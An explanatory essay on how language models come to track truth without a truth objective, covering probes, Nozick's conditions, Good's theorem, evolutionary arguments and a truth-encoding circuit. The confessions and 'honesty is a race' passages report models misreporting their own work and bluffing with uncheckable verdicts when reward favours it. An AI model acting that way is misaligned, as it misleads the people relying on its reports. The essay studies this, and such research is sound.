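# How truth-tracking can arise in AI models that are not trained for truth

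## What it means to track truth without being trained for it

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding agents, takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of it. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of text, then to produce answers that people approve of or that earn some other reward. Truth is not part of either target. The text includes conspiracy sites, novels and honest mistakes as well as encyclopedias, and people approve of many false statements. Yet the trained models separate true statements from false ones fairly well in many domains. Researchers only partly understand how this happens and whether truth is really the property that the models separate.

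When a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, each of which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier work found that a single flat boundary in that space can separate true statements, such as "The capital city of France is Paris" and "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as "The capital city of France is Rome". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain this finding. In the paper's own test on LLaMA3-8B, a classifier told true factual statements from altered ones with over 95% accuracy at all the middle and late layers. The classifier was given "true" and "false" labels, but the model learned to predict text without them, because no statement in that text carries such a label, as the post *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) explains.

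### Training, activations and probes

The first stage of training is pre-training. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability another time. The score is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Summed over a text, in the form that MIT lecture notes (2026) give, it is −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), and lower is better. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Rome" 0.02:

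- if the text goes on with "Paris", the loss is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11;
- if the text goes on with "Rome", the loss is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91.

In the second case, the model receives a heavy penalty for being right about France, because log loss measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes RLHF in simple terms: the model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated higher. At some point, a second model trained to predict the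 ratings usually takes over part of the rating. Developers also use rewards from programs, such as one that runs tests on code.

A model's activations are the lists of numbers inside it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, without access to the text, to find out what can be read from them. A probe might pick up trivial differences in wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this in the probes that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built in *The Geometry of Truth*. A classifier given only the wording, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 0.49, which is chance. The probes on two Llama-2 models scored 0.97.

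### Nozick's two conditions

A state can agree with the facts by luck, so agreement alone is too weak a notion of tracking. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a stronger one in 1981, reprinted as Nozick (1988), *Knowledge and Scepticism*. A person who truly believes a statement p tracks the truth of p when two further conditionals hold:

- if p were not true, the person would not believe it;
- if p were true, the person would believe it.

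One of Nozick's cases shows why the first conditional is needed. I have good evidence that a colleague in my office owns a Ford. The colleague doesn't, but a stranger who is also in the office does. My belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and justified, but I would have held it even if it had been false.

Nozick uses a story from Gilbert Harman to argue that the second conditional adds something to the requirements that p is true and that the person believes it. A dictator is killed and the first editions report it, but then all the media falsely deny it. One person never hears the denials and goes on believing the truth. Hearing them would have ended that belief, so it is true but does not reliably track the fact.

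For a language model, one can replace "believes p" with any state or output that can take a "true" or "false" value, such as a probe reading, a probability or an answer. Truth-tracking then means that the state or output varies with whether a statement is true, and would have differed if the truth had differed. The truth has this effect through the training text. If France had moved its capital to Lyon long ago, people would have written different sentences, and training on them would have produced a model with different activations. Harman's case applies almost unchanged. A model whose training text happened to contain only the first editions would be right about the dictator's death, but slightly more newspapers would have made it wrong.

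Nobody can rerun history to check such conditionals, but researchers can build small artificial worlds whose facts they choose. They can also test variation across statements, provided that some of the statements are plausible but false or implausible but true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes such a test. The prompt contained obvious cases, such as the falsehood "The Renaissance began in Japan", and the test items were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that follows what sounds true will accept the misconceptions, which breaks Nozick's first condition, and reject the surprising truths, which breaks the second. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between following truth and what sounds true, so more training did not steadily help. Sounding true is a proxy here,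 meaning a property that usually accompanies the target and that a model may learn instead.

### Representation, confidence and assertion

Truth-tracking can appear in a model's activations, in the probabilities it assigns to claims, or in what it asserts. Each can occur without the others, though people tend not to distinguish them when they say "the model knows".

A model can give correct answers before its activations linearly encode whether a statement is true. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a tiny transformer (the standard architecture of language models) on sequences of subject, attribute, subject, attribute, most of them correct. Within 1,000 batches, it predicted the right attribute on over 99% of the true sequences. A linear classifier could use the model's activations to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. For most of that time, the model answered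 correctly from memory.

A model can represent whether a statement is true without its answers reflecting it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models on negated statements about geography, using a statistic called d′ to measure how well they distinguished true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, and the maximum for this set was 4.54. Probes of the models' internal representations reached that maximum in all six. However, OLMo 2's answers scored only 0.80, and Apertus's scored −0.88, meaning that it tended to favour "true" more for the false statements than for the true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers rose to 3.36 and 4.54 respectively, while the probe scores stayed the same. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, answered perfectly before any fine-tuning, so not all base models have this gap.

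Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a more extreme gap in models that had already been post-trained. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and trained a classifier on the models' activations to rank the candidates. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. I read this as evidence of what a trained classifier can extract, which is slightly weaker than evidence that the model has the answer in a usable form.

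A calibrated model can still assert falsehoods. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims it holds at 70% are right 70% of the time. A model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but if it states a date sampled from those probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a base model that fits its training distribution well will produce some errors even if the training text contains none. If 20% of the people's birthdays in the training text are mentioned exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

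A model's share of right answers also reveals little about how it handles doubt. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a factual test, its older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to only 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) makes a related distinction between truthfulness, where a system's statements match the world, and honesty, where they match its beliefs. An honest system with false beliefs will assert falsehoods. The paper also warns that a system rewarded for stating a falsehood, and checked only for honesty, has an incentive to believe it.

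### What counts as a truth objective

A truth objective is a training signal that directly scores outputs or internal states for being true. Whether a signal qualifies depends on what the scorer checks.

| Training signal | What raises the score | Truth objective? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text prediction | Probability on the token that came next | No |
| Human approval | Higher ratings, from people or a model of their ratings | No |
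| Truth labels | Agreement with a label of "true" or "false" | Yes |
| Honesty reward | An accurate report | Yes, for what the report covers |
| Verified answers | Passing a check, such as a proof checker or reference answer | Yes, within the checker's domain |

*TruthRL* (2025) is a clear case of training for truth. Its default score is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a hallucination (a confident falsehood) and 0 for an abstention. If a model trained this way becomes more truthful, the scoring explains why.

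Honesty rewards are narrower truth objectives. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes training a model to follow its main answer with a "confession" that a judge scores solely for honesty. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then admitted in the confession that it had not met the constraint. Of the two rewards, only the one for the confession is a truth objective, and it covers claims about the model's own conduct.

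Tests can't confirm every true answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that must say whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the claim. No test can confirm "correct", because a program that passes its tests may still have bugs. Training that rewards "correct" whenever the tests find nothing will therefore reward some false verdicts.

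Whether training on human ratings counts as training for truth depends on what the raters are asked. Evans and colleagues list reinforcement learning on people's evaluations of truth among the methods modified for truthfulness, and training on clicks among those that may lead away from it. Ratings are truth labels, even when mistaken, if raters judge whether a statement is true, but they are signs of approval if raters choose the answer they prefer. Real rating guidelines can mix the two questions, which makes some training hard to classify.

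### Four senses of "derived"

In a model trained without a truth objective, any truth-tracking is derived, meaning that it arose because it helped with what training scored or as a by-product of that. This covers four rather different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that truth-tracking is a by-product with no effect on the model's outputs. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Testing whether it has an effect requires changing it and checking whether the outputs change. Laubrock shifted the activations of two base models along the direction that separates true from false negated statements and found no reliable effect on their answers. After fine-tuning, the same kind of shift moved the answers towards the correct one. A null result applies only to the layer, position and task tested.

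Truth-tracking may instead be an internal means that the model relies on to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask when a representation should count as a belief, list "accuracy" and "use" as separate requirements for this reason. They argue against sceptics that a system can track truth as a means even if truth was never its training goal. Showing this requires an intervention that changes behaviour in the right way, and by more than an arbitrary change of the same size would. Ravfogel and colleagues provide part of this evidence. LLaMA3-8B gave the correct word in a factual statement about 4.5 times lower probability when the statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and average "false" activation tended to raise that probability again.

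A third possibility is that telling the truth is a behavioural strategy that earns reward. If so, how often a model tells the truth should depend on how much reward it gets for doing so. In Bottman and Oblomkov's set-up, a valid counterexample earns a reward of r, bluffing with the uncheckable verdict earns b, and the model's counterexamples succeed with probability p. To a first approximation, honesty survives when pr > b. One of their code models started with p = 0.735, so with r = 1 an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average. That is more than a bluff earns when b = 0.5, but less than it earns when b = 0.9. In a logic task of the same form, honesty never collapsed in runs where pr was above b, but it did in many runs where pr was below b. When honesty collapsed on the easier version of that task, a probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still read the truth from the activations,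 so the model still represented the truth after it had stopped telling it.

The strongest claim is that the system has learned to pursue truth as a goal in itself. Evidence that a system uses true beliefs cannot establish this. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system that aims to deceive would also do better with more true beliefs. Better evidence would be that the model keeps telling the truth when doing so lowers its reward and in situations unlike its training, and that it finds new ways to get at the truth when the familiar ones are blocked.

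A model may stay honest after the reward for honesty is cut because honesty still earns it more reward, so persistence doesn't by itself show an attachment to honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on a harder version of the logic task under a generous reward, then cut the reward so that pr/b was 0.92, with p measured before any of this training. The model stayed at least 67% honest, while the same model trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. But the generous phase had also raised the model's success rate, p, from 0.66 to 0.77. This lifts the ratio to about 1.07, a level at which honesty still earned more reward.

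## Why accurate beliefs can serve another goal, and when they do not

Some researchers have argued that a system that only predicts words cannot be sensitive to truth. If they are right, a language model cannot track truth as a means to better prediction, and whatever researchers find inside it with probes needs another explanation.

### The argument from word prediction

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, but that a language model's training text contains only the forms. On this account, the model joins forms according to how they combined in that text, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because they are so used to looking for a speaker's intentions that they find coherence in text that nobody meant.

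Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the bare model, without the chatbot built around it, has no notion of truth. A model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was gone with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the Moon and the second is a fact about a novel, but the model produces both by predicting which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The same kind of prediction gives "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know.

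Shanahan rejects the reply that training might discover internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge, since such mechanisms would improve prediction. He argues that any such mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth", because the model cannot check its words against anything outside the text. The model may store knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that if a model trained to predict tokens has any beliefs, they are about correlations between tokens.

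### The investor's beliefs

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) says this argument confuses the score with the way to get a good score. Its example is an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because investors use those beliefs to make a profit. Similarly, even if training scores a model only on predicting the next token, an ability to tell true from false may help raise that score. In decision theory, an agent combines probabilities with utilities, which measure how much it wants each outcome. Everything it cares about is in the utilities, but it also needs the probabilities to choose well.

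Even if a model only predicts words, then, it does not follow that nothing inside it can be sensitive to truth. This does not show that any model can track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann call that a live hypothesis and a largely empirical matter, which seems right. Prediction might reward truth too weakly for a model to learn to track it. They also concede that a sceptic could accept that some internal state varies with truth and still deny that the state is about the world. They suggest looking for the latent variables a model uses. These are things the text does not state but that help to predict it, as a coin's bias helps to predict the next toss. One could then ask whether those variables amount to a model of the world.

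Part of the dispute is about when the word "belief" applies. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies having meant that language models can never have beliefs. His point was that we normally use the word for creatures that can check whether a pot is full of water and change what they say accordingly. The word fits a language model on its own badly, and fits better as developers add cameras, web access, the ability to run code, or a robot body.

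A model can track truth whether or not it has beliefs, just as a fuel gauge tracks the level in the tank without believing anything. A model also has indirect access to the world, through people who looked at it and wrote about it, so lack of access does not rule out internal mechanisms that are sensitive to truth. This access is poor and sometimes misleading, and how much truth gets through has to be measured.

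### Good's theorem

The investor example depends on the idea that information helps people get what they want. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that deciding after seeing new evidence never has a lower expected utility than deciding straight away, provided that getting the evidence uses no money, time or other resources. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Savage in the 1950s and Hosiasson in 1931 to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

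One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where the pictures will come out only in fine weather. Suppose that fine weather and rain are equally likely, that the trip is worth 100 if it is fine and −80 if it rains, and that staying at home is worth 0. A free forecast is right 80% of the time. The trip's expected value splits into a part from each forecast:

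| Forecast | Contribution of going | Contribution of staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 32 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.1 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = −22 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 |

Without the forecast, the photographer has to choose a whole column, and the better one is worth 10. With it, the photographer can choose the better entry in each row, for a total of 32. The general proof is the same observation in symbols. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of each hypothesis, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the probability of each piece of evidence given that hypothesis, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if the hypothesis is true. Then

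Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

because picking the best act separately for each piece of evidence can't do worse than picking one act for all of them.

The gain can be zero, though, because evidence has value only if it might change what the agent does. If the photographer loses only 20 when it rains, going contributes 38 under a "fine" forecast and 2 under a "rain" forecast. The photographer should go either way, so the forecast is worthless.

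The theorem also depends on assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion plainly false as it stands. One assumption is that looking does not change the facts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will learn and choose sensibly afterwards. A compulsive loser, who takes in the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option, fails this condition. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also recounts Hirshleifer's 1971 result that when someone acquires information, other people's responses can leave people worse off.

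The agent must also be able to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers cautious agents, who judge each option by its lowest expected value across a range of probabilities. Free information never hurts these agents if they may ignore it, but it can hurt them if they have to act on it.

Good's theorem also has a limit when applied to training and evolution. It calculates the expected gain from evidence using the agent's own probabilities, but training and natural selection reward actual results. An agent whose probabilities are badly wrong can expect to gain from evidence and lose by it instead. According to Hosiasson's argument, as Torsell reconstructs it, someone who places repeated bets will actually gain at least as much with more evidence, provided that the probabilities behind the bets match the actual frequencies. Despite its title,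 *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) contains a similar proof that the expected reproductive value of information is never negative in a basic evolutionary model.

### When the most accurate verdict is the wrong one

Good's agent keeps a probability for every possibility and weighs it against what is at stake. But an agent that must settle on yes or no can achieve its goal better with the less accurate answer.

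Suppose one in ten mushrooms of some kind is poisonous, and nobody can tell which. Eating a poisonous one is 100 times as bad as leaving a good one. A forager eats any mushroom they believe is safe.

| Belief about each mushroom | How often it is right | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It is safe" | 90% | 10 |
| "It is poisonous" | 10% | 0.90 |

Believing that every mushroom is poisonous is wrong nine times out of ten, but it leads to a much smaller expected loss than believing that every mushroom is safe. A forager who correctly believes that each mushroom has a 10% chance of being poisonous does just as well. Eating a mushroom has an expected loss of 10 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.90, so this forager leaves it too. The false belief helps only because it makes up for a crude way of deciding.

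It also fails when the forager uses it for another purpose. Suppose the forager wants to kill rats, and putting a poisonous mushroom in a trap gains 10 while a harmless one loses 5. A forager who believes every mushroom is poisonous sets the trap and loses 3.50 each time on average. One who estimates a 10% chance of poison sees that the trap isn't worth setting. But if eating were the only decision the forager ever faced, the rule "never eat these" would be enough, and keeping track of the probability would be wasted effort.

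### Natural selection as a precedent

Evolution is the best-studied process that selects for something other than truth. Natural selection acts on survival and reproduction, so it affects beliefs only through what they lead an animal to do. In 1969 the philosopher W. V. Quine thought this was enough to favor creatures that learn correctly from experience. He wrote, in a line that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, that those that keep drawing the wrong conclusions have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

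Alvin Plantinga disagreed in a 1993 argument against naturalism, which he describes as the view that there is no God or anything like God. If naturalism is true and human minds evolved, Plantinga argues, the probability that they are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. Anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution then has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two. The argument depends on the claim that many combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. For example, Paul could survive an encounter with a tiger by running away because he thinks it is dangerous and wants to live, or because he wants to pet it and believes that running away is the way to pet a tiger.

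Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that Plantinga had not shown that false beliefs would be as adaptive as true ones, partly because selection can only act on the variants that are available. Paul's belief also has to work in other situations. If he thinks the way to pet an animal is to run away from it, he will run away from a dog he wants to pet, unless another mistaken belief makes up for the first. Each new situation requires another such mistake, so piecemeal delusions are hard to sustain, though a single delusion that adjusts everything at once is still possible.

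Other examples don't depend on strange desires. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, recalls one from Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal survives more often because it sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. The commenter also mentions Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases, in which systematic errors in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. Peacocke's animal resembles the forager. It could see the distance correctly and run sooner, so the error helps only if something stops the animal from changing when it runs. If it used the same sense of distance to jump over streams, it might jump short and drown.

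Philosophers call these "better safe than sorry" cases, and Chris Stephens discussed them in his 2001 paper *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* Levinstein and Herrmann cite it as one of several papers that model when an agent should learn from its environment before acting. They distinguish two kinds of situation that do not favour accurate beliefs. In the first, there is little pressure towards true beliefs, a possibility for which they cite Stephen Stich's 1990 work. Inaccuracy can even be an advantage, as in Rory Smead's analysis of creatures that benefit from misperceiving the payoffs of a strategic interaction. In the second, it may be better to have no beliefs at all and always respond in the same way.

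### Fitness against truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution works against accurate perception. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark describe evolutionary games and simulations in which perception tuned to fitness can drive accurate perception to extinction. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues prove a theorem to the same effect in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

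They compare two strategies for an organism that chooses between things on the basis of sensory signals. "Truth" works out the single most probable state of the world behind each signal and values the signal at that state's fitness. "Fitness-only" averages the fitness of all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, the states are three foods:

| Food | How common | Fitness | Chance of signal A | Chance of signal B |
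| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The most probable food behind signal A is food 2, with a probability of 9/13, and the most probable food behind signal B is food 3, with a probability of 3/5. The Truth strategy compares only the fitness of these two foods, which is 4 for food 2 and 3 for food 3, so it picks A. But the average fitness is 5 behind A and 6.6 behind B, because there is a one-in-five chance that B signals the excellent food 1. The Fitness-only strategy compares these averages and picks B.

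Fitness-only never has the lower expected payoff, since by definition it picks the option with the highest. Prakash and colleagues also calculate how often its expected payoff is strictly higher. Over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, they put the chance at (n − 3)/(n − 1) or more for n possible percepts, which is a third for four percepts and 98% for 100. I would not rely on these figures, because the calculation treats all possible pairs of favourite options as equally likely. The strategies use the same probabilities and payoffs, so I would expect their favourites to coincide more often than that.

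"Truth" is also an odd name for the losing strategy, because it makes the forager's mistake of replacing a probability with a definite answer. Fitness-only, as defined, uses all the information in the signal about the world, as Good's agent would. The better argument for Hoffman's side is that an organism need not do the calculation. Evolution could build in the values 5 and 6.6, and the organism would choose correctly without representing anything about food. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful although they look nothing like what is happening on the hard drive.

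Built-in values stop working when the goal changes. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. When laying eggs, the frog loses nothing if very salty and very fresh pools look the same, since neither suits its eggs. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, the frog needs to tell those pools apart when it is hungry.

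Their simulation has 11 resources in a fixed order, from smallest to largest, and agents that see each one as either red or green. An agent's colour code is accurate, or "veridical", if it has a single boundary, for example with resources 1 to 5 red and 6 to 11 green. In each of 100 rounds, the agent learns the current payoff for every resource, works out which colour pays better on average, and takes a resource of that colour from those on offer. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, with rare random changes to the code. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions, or goals:

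- with one goal, an accurate code came to dominate in 8% of simulations, often because the best resources happened to lie at one end;
- with five goals, it did so in 12%;
- with 200 goals, it did so in most simulations;
- with 2,000 goals, it did so in 97%.

When there are 2,000 goals, an agent faces at most 100 of them in its lifetime, so a code specialised for its parents' goals is of little use to it.

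These results don't contradict the theorem, because the two make different assumptions about whether perception can change with the goal. Prakash and colleagues consider changing goals, and answer that Fitness-only still wins because both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment. But that assumes that Fitness-only can work out new averages whenever the goal changes, which requires keeping track of the probabilities of the underlying states. In the simulation, the agent can change its choices but not its colour code. Perception never needs to be accurate if it can change completely with each goal, but a fixed code that has to serve many goals does better if it preserves the facts on which they all depend.

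Berke and colleagues defend the fixed code by pointing to visual illusions, which persist after people learn that they are illusions, though they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about this. Two features of their simulation also limit the result. The code they count as accurate distinguishes only large from small, so the result covers only a coarse kind of accuracy. The payoffs follow smooth curves, so neighbouring resources tend to be worth similar amounts. If payoffs varied at random from one resource to the next, no number of goals would favour a code that groups neighbours together.

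### Conditions for pressure towards truth

Accuracy is most likely to help when a system has many different goals that depend on the same facts. The forecast that was useless to the photographer becomes useful if the photographer also has to decide whether to hang out the washing. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) covers the general case. Pre-training seems to meet this condition, since knowing that Paris is the capital of France helps a model predict news reports, timetables and school essays. A model's parameters also stay the same from one text to the next, like the colour code. But its activations change with the prompt, so it could represent truth in some contexts and something else in others.

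Training for another goal favours accurate beliefs only if errors in more than one direction hurt performance. When only one kind of mistake matters, a bias towards the safe side works as well as accuracy and is simpler. Under log loss, no single answer is always safe. However, log loss penalises a model for mispredicting the text, which may itself be wrong about the world.

The system also needs evidence good enough to change what it does. If a fact affected nothing anyone wrote, a model trained only on text has no evidence of it.

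Finally, the benefit of representing the facts has to exceed the resources it takes. Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free. The photographer should pay up to 22 for the forecast if rain would cost her 80, and nothing if rain would cost her 20. A neural network has limited capacity, so parameters that it uses to store one pattern are less available for others. If a proxy that needs little capacity, such as "sounds like something people say", predicts the text almost as well as truth does, there may be little pressure to learn the difference.

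## Inferring whether a text is true in order to predict what comes next

A model trained on text benefits from registering whether a text is true only if this improves its predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate this improvement in an artificial world whose facts they chose. They start from the hypothesis, which they call truth co-occurrence, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text opens with "It's well known that the moon landing was a hoax", a model that registers the falsehood can give a higher probability to the writer later calling the Earth flat.

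### The value of one bit

Each text in the artificial world has four tokens, x, y, x′ and y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "The capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality". The tokens y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, written g(x). For each text, a program tosses a weighted coin to set a hidden truth bit, T, which is 1 with probability ρ:

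- if T = 1, both attributes are correct, so y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′);
- if T = 0, the program draws both attributes at random from the set of all attributes, A.

T does not appear in the text, but a model that has memorized g can usually infer it from the first pair by checking whether y matches g(x). This works because a random attribute is correct with probability only 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes.

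Suppose a model has memorized g but ignores T. Its best prediction for the last token gives the correct attribute, g(x′), a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|, and each wrong attribute a probability of (1 − ρ)/|A|. A model that uses T can do better. When T = 1, it gives g(x′) a probability of 1 and has no loss. When T = 0, it spreads its probability evenly over all the attributes and has a loss of log |A|. The main experiments use 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, which gives these losses in bits (logarithms to base 2):

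| Model | Loss on true texts (99%) | Loss on false texts (1%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores T | 0.014 | 15.6 | 0.170 |
| Uses T | 0 | 9 | 0.090 |

The saving is 0.080 bits. As the number of attributes grows, it approaches the binary entropy of ρ,

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the average amount of information in one toss of the coin. With very many attributes, a wrong y′ can only come from a false text and a correct one almost always comes from a true text, so y′ reveals how the coin fell. A model that ignores T has to predict the coin as well as the attribute, and the coin's entropy is the price.

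The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true. It falls to 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8, 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 0.011 bits at ρ = 0.999. For comparison, even the best possible model has a loss of 9 bits on each of the two subjects, because the program picks them at random from 512.

At ρ = 0.99, more than four fifths of the saving comes from the 1% of texts that are false. On those texts, a model that ignores T is almost certain of the correct attribute, but the text gives a different one, so the log loss is high. When most texts are true, the truth bit is therefore useful mainly for identifying when the model should not rely on memory.

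### A circuit that compares memory with the text

To see how a network could compute T, Ravfogel and colleagues built a transformer with a single layer. Each token z has an input vector e_z and an output vector u_z, all at right angles to each other. The amount of u_z in the final vector is the model's score for z as the next token. At each position, the layer takes the tokens so far, multiplies their vectors by a learned matrix W, and adds the average to the current token's vector. Leaving out terms that depend only on position, training produces a matrix of this form, where the α's and β's are positive numbers:

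- W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)
- W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

The first line is the recall step. Given "The capital city of France", the matrix raises the score for "Paris" and subtracts the vector for the subject. The second line is the reverse. Given "Paris", the matrix adds the vector for the subject whose correct attribute is Paris, written g⁻¹(y), and lowers the score for "Paris". A position that attends to both tokens receives the sum:

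W(e_x + e_y) = −α₁ e_x + α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) + β₁ u_g(x) − β₂ u_y

If the text is true, g⁻¹(y) is x and g(x) is y, so the terms cancel in pairs, and the sum is zero when all four strengths equal 1. If the text gives "Rome" instead, all four terms remain: the Italian subject and "Paris" are added, and the French subject and "Rome" are subtracted. The squared length of the sum is greater for a false pair than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

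This difference in length is not yet a truth direction. The true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome contain the same four tokens as the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false ones. A flat boundary with both true vectors on one side and both false vectors on the other would require different sums, so none exists.

Transformers also normalize their vectors, which in this model means dividing each one by its length. At the first attribute, the vector consists of the attribute's input vector and a vector marking the position, each of length 1, plus half of the sum above. With all strengths equal to 1, its length is √2 ≈ 1.41 for a true pair and √3 ≈ 1.73 for a false one. Dividing by the length reduces the position component from 1 to 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones. A threshold between these values separates true pairs from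 false ones, so the direction of the position vector is now a truth direction.

Normalization also adjusts the model's confidence. When the model reaches "Churchill's nationality", recall adds some of the output vector for "British". If the first pair was true, the whole vector is shorter, so dividing by its length gives "British" a higher score and makes the model more confident. If the first pair was false, "British" gets a lower score and ties with "Paris", which nothing has cancelled. The best prediction for a false text would spread the probability evenly over all the attributes. The circuit's prediction does become flatter, but it keeps small peaks at "Paris" and "British".

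### Recall before comparison

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues let a one-layer network learn everything, including its token vectors and where to attend. The network recalled the correct attributes within 1,000 batches but did not linearly encode truth until about batch 7,500. In between, it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even in false texts, where the next token was almost always something else. That probability fell at roughly the time the network began to linearly encode truth. By then it had seen about a million texts, only about 10,000 of them false.

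One would expect this order if truth encoding depends on comparison, because a network cannot compare the text with an attribute it has not memorized. Making false texts rarer delayed the second phase but did not prevent it. Even at ρ = 0.999, where the truth bit carries 0.011 bits of information, a truth direction eventually emerged.

Some of the trained networks worked differently from the circuit described above. In the one-layer network, the representations of a subject and its correct attribute pointed in roughly opposite directions along the main axis of variation, so they cancelled when averaged. As the theory predicts, a probe succeeded after normalization but did no better beforehand than always guessing the more common class. In four of five runs with three layers, the network compared the subject and attribute at the first attribute, then copied the result to the second subject.

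The same pattern appeared with English sentences. CounterFact is a dataset of simple factual statements, such as where people were born or which languages they speak. The researchers made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so that 99% of the pairs were true. They trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers, which included the feed-forward parts that the simplest model lacks. These models first memorized the facts and later separated true sentences from false ones. By the end of training on sentences about where people work, the last layer separated the two almost perfectly.

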